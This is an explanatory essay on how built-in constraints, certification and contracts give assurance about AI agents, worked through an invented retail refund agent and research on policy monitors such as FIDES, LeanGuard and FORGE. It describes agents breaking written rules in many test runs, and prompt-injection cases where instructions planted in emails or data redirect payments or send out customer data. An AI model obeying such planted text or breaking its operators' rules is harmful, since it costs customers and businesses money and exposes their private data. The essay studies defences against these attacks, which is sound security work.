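# Built-in constraints, certification and contracts as sources of AI assurance

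## What assurance is, and three places it can come from

In engineering and computer security, assurance means the grounds someone has for believing that a system will behave as claimed. The most useful definition for AI in *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Companies now let AI systems send messages and pay out money on their behalf, and the people who depend on the results can rarely inspect those systems.

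Grounds for confidence in an AI system can come from three places. The builder can design a limit into the system, outside the model, that prevents a forbidden action for as long as the limit holds (a built-in constraint). An outside body can examine the system against stated criteria (an audit) and then formally declare that it meets a standard (certification). Or someone can sign a contract that makes them legally responsible for what goes wrong.

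### Claims, and the people who act on them

Confidence has to be about something specific, so an assurance claim is a statement that a named system has a named property under stated conditions, with a stated confidence. This is a shorter form of the definition NIST takes from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1, which defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that an unambiguously defined property stays within limits, with a limit on the uncertainty as well, for a given period and under stated conditions.

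Whoever acts on such a claim is the relying party. The phrase comes from digital certificates. Several definitions in NIST's entry for *relying party* describe an entity that depends on someone else's certificate or assertion about who it is dealing with, typically before processing a transaction or granting access. For an AI system, the relying party may be a buyer, a regulator or a user.

An invented example makes this concrete. A retailer runs a refund agent, an AI system that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It handles 100,000 requests a year, or about 274 a day. The retailer would like to be able to make three claims about it:

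- Claim A: the agent issues no refund above $200 without a person's approval.
- Claim B: no customer data goes to an outside address, meaning one that belongs neither to the retailer nor to the customer concerned.
- Claim C: what the agent tells customers about the refund policy is correct.

The retailer relies mainly on claim A, its customers on B and C, and a data-protection regulator on B. All three claims still need conditions and a stated level of confidence. It is unclear, for example, whether claim A holds when a customer's email contains text written to trick the agent, or while an engineer is repairing the payment system. The wording of claim A also falls short of its purpose, because the claim would remain true even if the same fraudster received twenty refunds of $199.

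### Why nobody can assure that "the system is safe"

The claim "the system is safe" doesn't specify a property, so no evidence could settle it. Much AI research has the same problem. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as telling the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without explaining the word. The benchmarks' unstated expectations also conflict. One requires an agent always to ask permission before sharing private information, while another rewards sharing it in "suitable" social settings.

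Precise requirements turned out to be far more tractable. Hong and colleagues took three benchmarks, for airline bookings, in-car assistants and medical records, and asked which of the stated requirements ordinary program code could enforce. The answer was 93 of 126, or 74%, and nearly all of those needed only simple checks. (For the medical benchmark the researchers had a language model write the requirements, so that part of the figure is weaker evidence about what hospitals would ask for.)

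There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the general promise. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) models a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that reads each output and blocks it or lets it through. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and no others. For a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given string is forbidden.

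If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard supplies such an algorithm. To decide whether a string is forbidden, someone can search through prompts and random seeds until the model produces that string, then run the guard on it. No such algorithm can exist for some policies, such as one that forbids exactly those programs that would perform a harmful action when run. Any guard that stops all of those programs must also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

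The theorem is limited in two ways. Real models stop at a maximum length, and for outputs of bounded length a perfect guard does exist in principle, though no general method builds it from the length limit. The theorem also counts strings without considering how often they occur, so it sets no minimum on the average error rate, and a guard might still be very good in ordinary use. The theorem does rule out a blanket guarantee, and Amer and colleagues want anyone offering a system to answer a narrower question: "What, precisely, is being assured?"

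The answer differs across the refund agent's claims. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that sees every action and can stop any of them can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of actions. Claim A is close to that case because a refund is a single instruction to the payment system, with an amount and either an approval or none. Claim B is harder because, although sending a message is an observable action, whether the message contains customer data depends on where its contents came from.

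Claim C depends on what sentences mean. The theorem does not prove it unenforceable, since its result about truth concerns arithmetic, and a refund policy is a short document. In practice, though, nobody can list every way of misstating that document. Hong and colleagues accordingly put "no hallucination" rules, which forbid an agent to make things up, among those that code cannot enforce. The retailer could instead make a weaker claim, that the agent always displays a fixed text of the policy. Code can enforce that, but the claim would not cover anything the agent adds in its own words.

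### Four regulators and three sources

The comparison between limits in code and obligations in law goes back to Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who wrote about the early internet. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, argued that four things regulate conduct: law, through the threat of punishment; social norms, through a community's disapproval; markets, through price; and architecture, the physical world as people find it or have built it. On the internet, the counterpart of architecture is code. For example, a site that requires a password regulates who comes in. Lessig's earlier *The Constitution of Code* listed only three constraints and left the market to a footnote. Grimmelmann (2005) names Joel Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica" as the most important precursor to Lessig's idea.

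Lessig also noticed that the four differ in timing. Law punishes people after they act, while architecture constrains them as they act: "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on". But code constrains only people who cannot get around it, and Lessig noted that hackers might be able to enter a service without a password.

The sources of assurance differ in when they take effect. A built-in constraint is a form of architecture and works at the moment of action, as when the payment system rejects the $350 refund. A contract is a form of law. It can't physically prevent a breach, and its remedies mostly come afterward, but a supplier who expects to pay for breaches has a reason to take care beforehand.

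Certification is not one of Lessig's four constraints. It gains force from the market when buyers prefer certified products and from law when a statute requires a certificate. Most certification takes place before use. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a blog post from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), describes certification as comparing a process, product or person with established standards, and accreditation as checking that the certifiers are competent. The post distinguishes these from open-ended risk assessment, which examines how a system works and what harm it might do, and criticizes the loose use of "audit" for both kinds of assurance.

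Examining a system before use suits a bridge better than it suits the refund agent, which runs all year and whose supplier may replace the underlying model in any month. The standards do not yet fully account for this difference. The scope statement in the final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for assurance, leaves out services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis.

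In practice, the sources are combined. One of Lessig's examples is a 1994 US statute that required telephone companies to choose a network design that made wiretapping easier, so the law took effect through architecture. Similarly, the retailer's contract with its supplier can require a $200 limit in code, and an auditor can check that the limit is there. It is still worth examining each source separately, because a combination has the weaknesses of its parts.

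### What people mean by "guardrails"

People use the word "guardrail" for both built-in constraints and learned behaviour, which causes much confusion about AI assurance. Learned behaviour is what a model tends to do because of its training or instructions. It makes a forbidden action less likely but does not block it.

Even technical writing mixes the two. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes guardrails as external constraints, in contrast to training a model to behave safely, but then includes further training in its first layer of guardrails. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) groups prompt constraints, which are instructions in the text the model reads, with layers of rule-based checks. A buyer who hears that the refund agent "has guardrails" for large refunds therefore can't tell whether the payment system will block them or the model has only been instructed not to issue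 them.

Hong and colleagues measured the difference on 50 airline customer-service tasks, some with customers who were trying to get around the rules. With the airline's policy written only in the model's instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke at least one code-enforceable rule in 52% of runs. The newer GPT-5 did so in 20%, and in another 10% the researchers could not tell whether it had. When they put the same rules into code around the agent's tools, the rate fell to zero for both models. This follows from the design, because the code rejects any call that breaks a rule, but the result applies only to rules that code can express. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because each rejected call returned an explanation and the model could try something else.

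GPT-5 dates from 2025, and stronger models presumably fail less often. But even a failure rate of 0.2%, a hundred times lower than GPT-5's, would give the retailer 200 bad cases a year if it handled 100,000 requests.

Some products fall between the two categories. In a common design, a second AI model reads the agent's proposed actions and vetoes the bad ones. Code outside the agent may enforce the veto, but the second model's decision to use it is learned behaviour, so the check should be classed that way for assurance purposes. It may be well worth having, and it can catch fabricated statements that fixed rules miss, but it does not make a forbidden action impossible.

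Lessig's nearest equivalent to learned behaviour is the social norm. He observed that norms work partly because people internalise them in advance. Someone who has internalised a rule against theft will usually leave an unlocked till alone. A shopkeeper may reasonably count on that for small sums, but still locks the safe.

### Two tests

Two tests allow a fair comparison between a line of code, a certificate and a signed agreement. The first is whether the claim is verifiable, meaning that someone who does not trust the party making it can check it. A verifiable claim must be precise, but precision is not enough. Claim A might be exact to the cent, yet the retailer's customers still could not check it because the payment records are on a server they will never see.

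Watching a system for a while supports a claim about it less than most people expect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without one. The same reasoning applies if we count requests instead of hours. If the refund agent went a year without breaking claim B, that record alone would support only about a 50% chance that it gets through a second year without breaking it.

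Knowing how a system works lets an assessor forecast further from the same clean record. If conventional engineering analysis has already made the assessor 95% confident that the system contains no relevant faults, the forecast can be about ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that machine-learned components can benefit in this way, because their inner workings are too opaque for the analysis. They therefore prefer to surround the AI with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand, and to base as much of the argument as possible on those guards. For example, an engineer can read the few lines of code that enforce a $200 limit in a way that nobody can yet read a large model's weights.

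The other test is how gracefully a source of assurance fails the relying party, as each sometimes will. This has four measures: how quickly somebody notices the failure, how far it spreads, whether people can reverse it, and whether the injured are compensated.

A fault spreads further the longer it goes unnoticed. If a fault in the refund agent affects every request and goes unnoticed for 30 days, it reaches about 8,200 requests. Safety engineers design systems to limit both the spread and the delay. Bloomfield and Rushby describe dividing a system into regions that contain faults, and treating the logs as a critical part because investigators need them afterwards. They cite as a warning Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, whose failures were very hard to prove.

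Whether a harm can be reversed depends mostly on what kind it is. The retailer can sometimes recover a refund it paid by mistake, but nobody can recall a customer list that has been emailed to a stranger.

Compensation depends on having someone to pursue who can pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), an economic analysis of when to rely on lawsuits or safety rules, emphasizes two weaknesses of lawsuits: the party at fault may be unable to pay for the full harm, or may never be sued. The second weakness affects Claim C, because a customer whom the agent wrongly talks out of a $60 refund is unlikely to hire a lawyer and may never find out that the money was due.

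## Constraints enforced outside the model

In the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), James P. Anderson developed the idea of placing a trusted checkpoint between an untrusted program and everything it could damage. The report was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson's checkpoint, called a reference monitor, checks every attempt to use a file or device against a record of who may do what. He set three conditions for it: the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, every attempt must pass through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

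The same applies to the refund agent. A $200 limit gives little protection if the agent can edit the file that stores it, or if another route to the payment system skips the check. If the limit is buried in a million lines of tangled code, it may well work, but nobody has good grounds for saying that it does.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The best known, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. A refund agent doesn't need to change prices or export the customer list, so the retailer should not give it tools that do those things. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default, and protections to be easy enough that people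 would use them routinely.

A reference monitor does not need information about how the program it checks works, which is why the idea suits AI models. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called FORGE that treats the agent as a black box that might attempt anything. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts it uses are accurate. For example, a rule like "only after a person has approved" depends on a record of earlier events, and a wrong record gives a wrong verdict. FORGE also misses some actions, such as when the agent's code writes directly to a network connection and bypasses the software interfaces that FORGE monitors.

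In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose a form of least privilege in which an agent can reach nothing by default and receives, for each task, a narrow, revocable permission that names the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. They point out that rules that only control connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from telling an approved one too much, as when a user's medical details reach a restaurant-booking service.

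### Two measured effects in ordinary software

Evidence that built-in constraints reduce harm in practice comes mostly from older technology, such as memory-safe programming languages. In C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers use such mistakes to take over devices. Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these mistakes, either by rejecting the faulty program when it is compiled or by stopping it while it runs.

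Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Jeffrey Vander Stoep, an engineer on Android's security team, reported in *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 35%. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert put the share at 24%.

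The change of language was one of several possible causes. Google was also improving its automated bug-hunting tools and hardening its remaining C and C++ code, and Vander Stoep noted in 2022 that correlation need not mean causation. Old code also gets safer as people find and fix its bugs, which helps explain how the total fell so fast even though Google left most of the old code in place.

In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep counted one memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of around 1,000 per million lines for C and C++. Engineers caught the Rust vulnerability before release. People have had less time to search the Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

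Hardware security keys are the other case. An employee who receives a one-time login code can be tricked into typing it on a fake site, which passes it on to the real one. A security key instead signs a message that includes the address of the site the browser is visiting, so the real site rejects a signature made for the fake one, even if the employee was fooled.

Google required all employees to use security keys from early 2017. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in July 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing, so far as the company knew. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the keys, because Google did not say how many accounts it had lost when employees used one-time codes, and its other defences may also have helped.

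In a 2019 Google study with New York University and the University of California, San Diego, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while no user who relied only on security keys fell victim. Those users had chosen the keys, though, and were probably more careful than most.

### Claim A as a rule

The payment system can enforce claim A with a single rule that allows a refund of *x* dollars on an order only if *x* ≤ 200 or the system holds a valid approval for that amount on that order. Hong and colleagues use a nearly identical example, with a $50 limit, and observe that an attacker's trick or an honest mistake can violate such a requirement. The rule blocks the refund in both cases because it does not depend on the agent's reason for paying.

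Most of the difficulty is in defining "valid", and *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that handles this carefully. LeanGuard allows an action only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the check itself runs without error. It therefore refuses when data is missing or garbled. An approval counts only if it comes from a trusted screen, and it covers one exact proposal and can be used only once. The model can't meet the approval requirement by asserting that the customer or a manager has agreed. LeanGuard also records each action before carrying it out, so an agent that retries after a timeout cannot pay twice.

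Their retail example resembles the refund agent. A customer wants to exchange an item, but an attacker has planted a note in the data the agent reads, with an instruction to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Without the monitor, the agent follows the instruction. The monitor blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed, so the agent asks the customer and then makes a correct call.

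Because LeanGuard keeps a history, it can also express the limit that claim A leaves out. A rule could add up all refunds to one account over 30 days and require approval once the total passes $200. The fraudster's first refund of $199 would go through, but a second would bring the total to $398 and need approval. The rule would still allow twenty such refunds to twenty different accounts.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, with five small models from the Qwen family. Without it, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids. With it they carried out none, and the share of tasks completed went from 72.7% to 70.9%, which is within the noise, provided that each refusal came with an explanation. The policies for all three businesses came to 45 rules in 583 lines of code. A careful reader can get through that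 in an afternoon, so Anderson's demand for smallness is realistic for rules of this type. (The researchers also proved mathematically that the checker applies the rules as written.)

Stronger models show much the same pattern. Palumbo and colleagues ran similar retail and airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all released between November 2025 and February 2026. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini did slightly worse on both. The typical check took less than a millisecond.

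### Claim B through labels

Claim B requires that customer data not reach outside addresses. To enforce this, the monitor must be able to trace where a message's contents came from, because the agent may paraphrase an order history or mix it into other text.

Information-flow control supplies that knowledge by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, May 2025) describes the best-documented version for AI agents, Microsoft's FIDES. A FIDES label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted, meaning that an attacker could not have written it, and the other records who may read it.

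When the agent combines pieces of data, FIDES combines their labels by an operation called a join, which always takes the more cautious option. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from two documents may go only to people allowed to read both, so the sets of readers intersect:

(trusted, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (untrusted, {B, C, D}) = (untrusted, {B, C})

FIDES labels a model's output with the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, without determining which inputs actually influenced the output. Before each tool call, a policy engine, which is ordinary program code, compares the labels with the policy for that tool and either runs the call or blocks it.

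Suppose a customer, Dana, emails the retailer. Her email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the retailer and Dana. Her order record is trusted and has the same permitted readers. After the agent has read both, everything it writes has the label (untrusted, {retailer, Dana}). The engine allows a reply to Dana because she is a permitted reader. If her email contains a hidden instruction to send her order history to some other address, and the model follows it, the engine blocks the message.

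If the agent also looks up an order belonging to another customer, Leo, the set of readers shrinks to {retailer, Dana} ∩ {retailer, Leo} = {retailer}. The engine then blocks even an ordinary reply to Dana. This is the right result for claim B, since the reply might contain Leo's address, but it is a nuisance when the reply does not.

Several things have to be true before the retailer can rely on this:

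- The labels must be right. If an attacker has changed the email address on Dana's account, the engine will treat the attacker as Dana.
- The policy must have no exception for trusted contexts. FIDES can be set up to let a message go to an unlisted reader if no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it, on the theory that the user must have intended it. But a model can pick the wrong address without any attacker's help.
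- No single tool may both fetch data and send it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A monitor that looks only at what the agent has read so far will let the call through, so it must add the label of the data that the tool is about to fetch.

Even then, the guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If the agent opened a certain public web page only for customers with large orders, someone watching that page would learn something about those customers, even though no labelled data had left the system. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. Closing it would require banning nearly every outwardly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

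### Letting the agent still pay refunds

FIDES's basic policy blocks any consequential action once data labelled untrusted has entered the model's context. Customers' emails are untrusted and refunds are consequential, so the policy, read strictly, would stop the refund agent from issuing any refund that a customer requests by email.

FIDES deals with this by hiding untrusted data from the model that makes the plan. The text of an email goes into a named variable, and the planning model sees only the name. It can put questions about the contents to an isolated model that has no tools, and it can restrict the form of the answer. For the refund agent, this could work as follows:

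1. The mail server confirms the sender's address, and the agent looks up the orders under that address. Both pieces of data are trusted.
2. FIDES stores the body of the email in a variable.
3. The planning model asks the isolated model which of the customer's three recent orders the email wants refunded, if any. There are four permitted answers.
4. The planning model requests the refund, taking the amount and the payment card from the order record.
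5. The payment system applies the rule for claim A.

A choice among four answers carries two bits of information, too little to contain an instruction or a bank account number. FIDES includes the form of the answer in the label, so the policy can accept a yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer from an untrusted source and reject free text. Someone still has to decide whether two bits are acceptable, because a fraudster can falsely claim that a parcel arrived broken just by choosing one of the four answers, and the label won't show that the claim is false.

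### How well FIDES worked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Twenty succeeded against the best defence without guarantees, in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads anything, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on.

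The policy check deserves the credit for this. An ordinary agent with the same policies also stopped every attack, while FIDES with its policies off let 21 through. The hiding of untrusted data is there to preserve usefulness, as the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking make clear:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
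| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, the policies cut the ordinary agent's score from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered some of that loss, reaching 50%. Many of the banking failures were intended. Those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill, and the policy engine cannot distinguish this from an attack.

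The result of zero successful attacks needs two qualifications. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES. The researchers read these and excluded them because the policy had blocked the action or allowed it as harmless, or because the attack only changed some wording. More importantly, AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them, marking as untrusted every field that one of the benchmark's attacks used. A retailer labelling its own data won't know in advance which fields future attacks will use.

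GPT-4o dates from May 2024. The team also tested o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, which handled the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks under the policies, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. These completion rates are now badly out of date. The security result should stay valid for longer, because the engine's decision depends on the labels and not on the model's capability.

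### What later systems changed

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a Microsoft system built on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and each tool's policy, so the model can plan a route that will not be blocked. The model can also request a person's approval for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the person approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

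Running on GPT-5 (August 2025), Prudentia completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 35.1% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the agent that always asks is the fair comparison, since companies that don't use labels usually make a person approve such actions. They assume that the person judges correctly each time. People who see too many approval requests tend to start approving them without checking, which is a reason to want fewer requests.

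Palumbo and colleagues changed the policy instead. Their finer rules check whether the user requested the specific effect and where the recipient or account number came from, so an agent may still act after reading untrusted text. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks under these rules, against 33.2% under FIDES's policy and 83.7% with no monitor. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9% under the finer rules and to 0.6% under FIDES's. The gain over FIDES is partly an artefact of the comparison, because they applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard agent and not to the full FIDES planner.

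Agents that remember things between sessions need labels that also persist. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and is told to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, the agent can follow exactly the plan the user wanted and still send the money to the wrong account. Their system stores the labels with the data and restores them when the agent uses the data again. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the flow checks cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the tasks required the agent to act on outside information.

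### Labels that spread

These losses all occur because labels can only become more restrictive as data is combined. Over a long task, more and more of the agent's work therefore ends up under the strictest label it has encountered. Researchers call this label creep.

Suppose a single agent remembers everything and makes 20 tool calls. If one call, at a random point, returns sensitive data, that call and all later ones count as sensitive, which is 52.5% of the calls on average. If four calls at random points return sensitive data, the average is 84%.

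Dividing the work among several agents helps, because each starts with a clean context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues measured how much this helps in a simulation (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, November 2026). They generated 1,000 artificial tasks, each a network of 20 tool calls in which some calls need the results of others. They spread each task's calls among five agents and marked between 4 and 20 of the calls as sensitive. An agent became permanently sensitive once it made a sensitive call, received sensitive data, or passed it along.

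The researchers connected the agents in different ways, including a ring, a star with a central coordinator, and a mesh linking every agent to every other. They measured loss as the share of tool calls that were sensitive or came from an agent that had become sensitive. They also measured excess loss, which is how much greater the loss was than it would be for the same task if every agent could send results directly to wherever they were needed.

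With four sensitive calls, the excess was about 5 percentage points for the star, 3 for the ring and none for the mesh. The star does badly because everything passes through the coordinator. Across nine arrangements, loss almost always fell as the density of connections rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Adding agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents each reduced the loss further.

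The drawback of direct connections is that somebody must monitor each one. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of twenty has 190. No arrangement eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to lower a label.

The simulation probably overstates how much useful work would be lost in practice. It used no actual model, gave the agents no way to lower a label, and counted every sensitive call as a loss, even though a real policy would allow many of them. For example, replying to Dana about her own order is a sensitive call, but it is also part of the refund agent's job. The easiest remedy for this agent is to start each customer's request in a fresh context, so that Leo's data and Dana's are never in the same context.

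Longer tasks need a way around blocked messages, because Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label has blocked a message, the agent cannot unblock it by reading more. Their system allows approval for that one call, a trusted tool that cleans or classifies the data, or a disposable copy of the agent that does the risky reading and returns only a short answer in a fixed form. In 1,320 test runs with these protections, they observed no successful attacks, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. If those runs were typical of the attacks an agent will face, the true rate of successful attacks is likely to be below about 0.2%, but real attackers would adapt to the defence.

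### Rules that are too narrow

Companies already have policies in ordinary language, but turning them into code by hand is slow. Hong and colleagues coded 23 of 88 written rules for their medical benchmark. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a paper from the company Sondera, describes a system that automates this work. A language model drafts rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. A program then checks the drafts for errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether they match the original text. The cycle repeats until the rules pass.

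Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 recorded runs in which agents had satisfied all of the hand-coded rules. The generated rules would have blocked 167 of them. The researchers present this as better coverage of the written policy, which it may be, but they did not measure whether the agents could still do useful work. The generated rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record, and an agent that is rarely allowed to change records would not be much help in a hospital.

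The same paper reports, from the company's field tests, that overly narrow policies make agents so much less useful that developers disable the protections entirely, though it gives no figures. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle about ease of use was meant to prevent this outcome. When Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change anything, direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

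A model can write the rules without making enforcement random, as long as a person reviews and finalizes them before use. However, a mistaken rule would be enforced consistently. Palumbo and colleagues, who also translate policies with a language model, therefore check that every written requirement has a rule and that no rule lacks a requirement.

### Why claim C escapes

Suppose the refund policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the agent tells Dana she has 30 days from purchase. Claim C is false, even though the agent used a permitted tool to message a permitted reader. Everything it read, including the policy, may have been trusted. The correct sentence would have had the same label, recipient and tool call as the wrong one, so a rule based only on those properties cannot distinguish them.

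Labels record where information came from, but a model can still misread a reliable source. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can't protect against hallucinations or misunderstandings. In one FIDES test, the task was to change a user's password if a bank transaction looked suspicious. The agent decided that a large transaction was suspicious without reading any of the transaction descriptions, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the agent, and the benchmark marked the task as a success.

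Many monitors don't examine the agent's conversation. Mondl and colleagues' rules can block the agent's tool calls but not what it writes. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer. Similarly, the rule for claim A will stop the agent from paying Dana $350 without approval, but not from promising her the money.

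A rule can use a model for the part that depends on meaning. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a database system that uses a model to decide, for instance, whether a product description refers to a shirt, and only that judgement is subject to the model's uncertainty. For claim C, the entire rule is a judgement about meaning, so all of it is subject to that uncertainty.

The remaining defences rely on learned behaviour. Classifiers are models trained to spot bad inputs or outputs. With trained refusals, the agent's own model has learned to decline. Both sometimes fail, and a persistent attacker can exploit that. If a classifier caught 99% of attacks and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers who adapted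 to two trained defences beat them every time, and beat twelve other defences almost as easily.

Such checks are more useful for Claim C, which mostly concerns honest mistakes, because these do not adapt to the checks. If the agent misstated the policy in 1,000 replies a year, and a second model compared each reply with the policy text and caught 90% of the errors, 100 wrong replies would still reach customers. The retailer could estimate that number by having staff read a random sample of replies, and then make a claim about the error rate.

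## How certification works, from standard to certificate

A retailer that samples its agent's replies learns how often claim C fails, but its customers have to trust the retailer's report of the result. Certification adds an outside check. Someone writes a standard, an accreditor approves auditors, an auditor examines a sample of a company's evidence and issues a certificate, and a relying party reads the certificate. The relying party doesn't have to investigate, but it learns much less than the auditor did because each step leaves out some information.

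### What each step loses

A standard has to suit banks and hospitals as well as retailers, so it cannot mention a $200 refund limit. It typically requires a company to identify and control its risks, which leaves out the specific claim the retailer cares about. Standards also arrive late. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) drew on interviews with experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) identifies no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit the most capable AI systems against.

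The accreditor checks whether auditors are competent and independent, but does not examine the vendor's system. An auditor who is good at reviewing company procedures may not know how to attack an AI agent with planted instructions, so it matters what kind of work the accreditation covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lists codes for the types of AI that an assessor may be approved to examine. AI agents share a code with all other "emerging AI technologies" that fit no other code.

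Auditors rarely have time to examine every record, so they check a sample. Suppose the refund agent paid 5,000 refunds above $200 last year, and 50 of them, or 1%, went out without approval. An auditor who checks 60 at random has a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs to check about 300 records and find no failures.

Small groups of customers are harder still. If 1% of customers write in a language that the agent handles badly, a random sample of 300 requests will include about three from this group. If the auditor samples all requests at random, a guarantee for the group takes 100 times as many records as auditing the group separately, or about 30,000 here (deVadoss, 2026, *Conformance as a Distribution*). For claim A, the auditor can do better by reading the rule in the payment system and confirming that no payment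 can bypass it.

The certificate then condenses the auditor's working papers to one page with a company name, a standard, a scope and some dates. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditor excluded and why, including any access that the company refused, but a one-page certificate has no room for that. The relying party may not even read the page. If the scope is the supplier's analytics product, the certificate doesn't cover the refund agent, but a buyer who sees only the logo on the supplier's website can't know this.

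### Management systems and controls

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to manage its AI through policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management, which together make up a "management system". The certificate states that the organisation runs such a system within a given scope. It is usually valid for three years, with a shorter check each year.

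SOC 2 is a report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed for companies that handle other companies' data. An accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls, which are specific safeguards such as removing a departing employee's access. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Both types are opinions rather than certificates, but a Type 2 report is more informative than most certificates because it lists the accountant's tests and any failures.

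The supplier writes the description of its own controls and chooses which topics to include beyond security, such as confidentiality or the accuracy of processing. A SOC 2 report could therefore be good evidence for claim A if the supplier lists the approval rule as a control and the accountant tests it. A report from a supplier that doesn't list the rule might look just as clean. Both reports cover a past period, so a clean result for January to June is only indirect evidence about July.

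### Products under the EU AI Act

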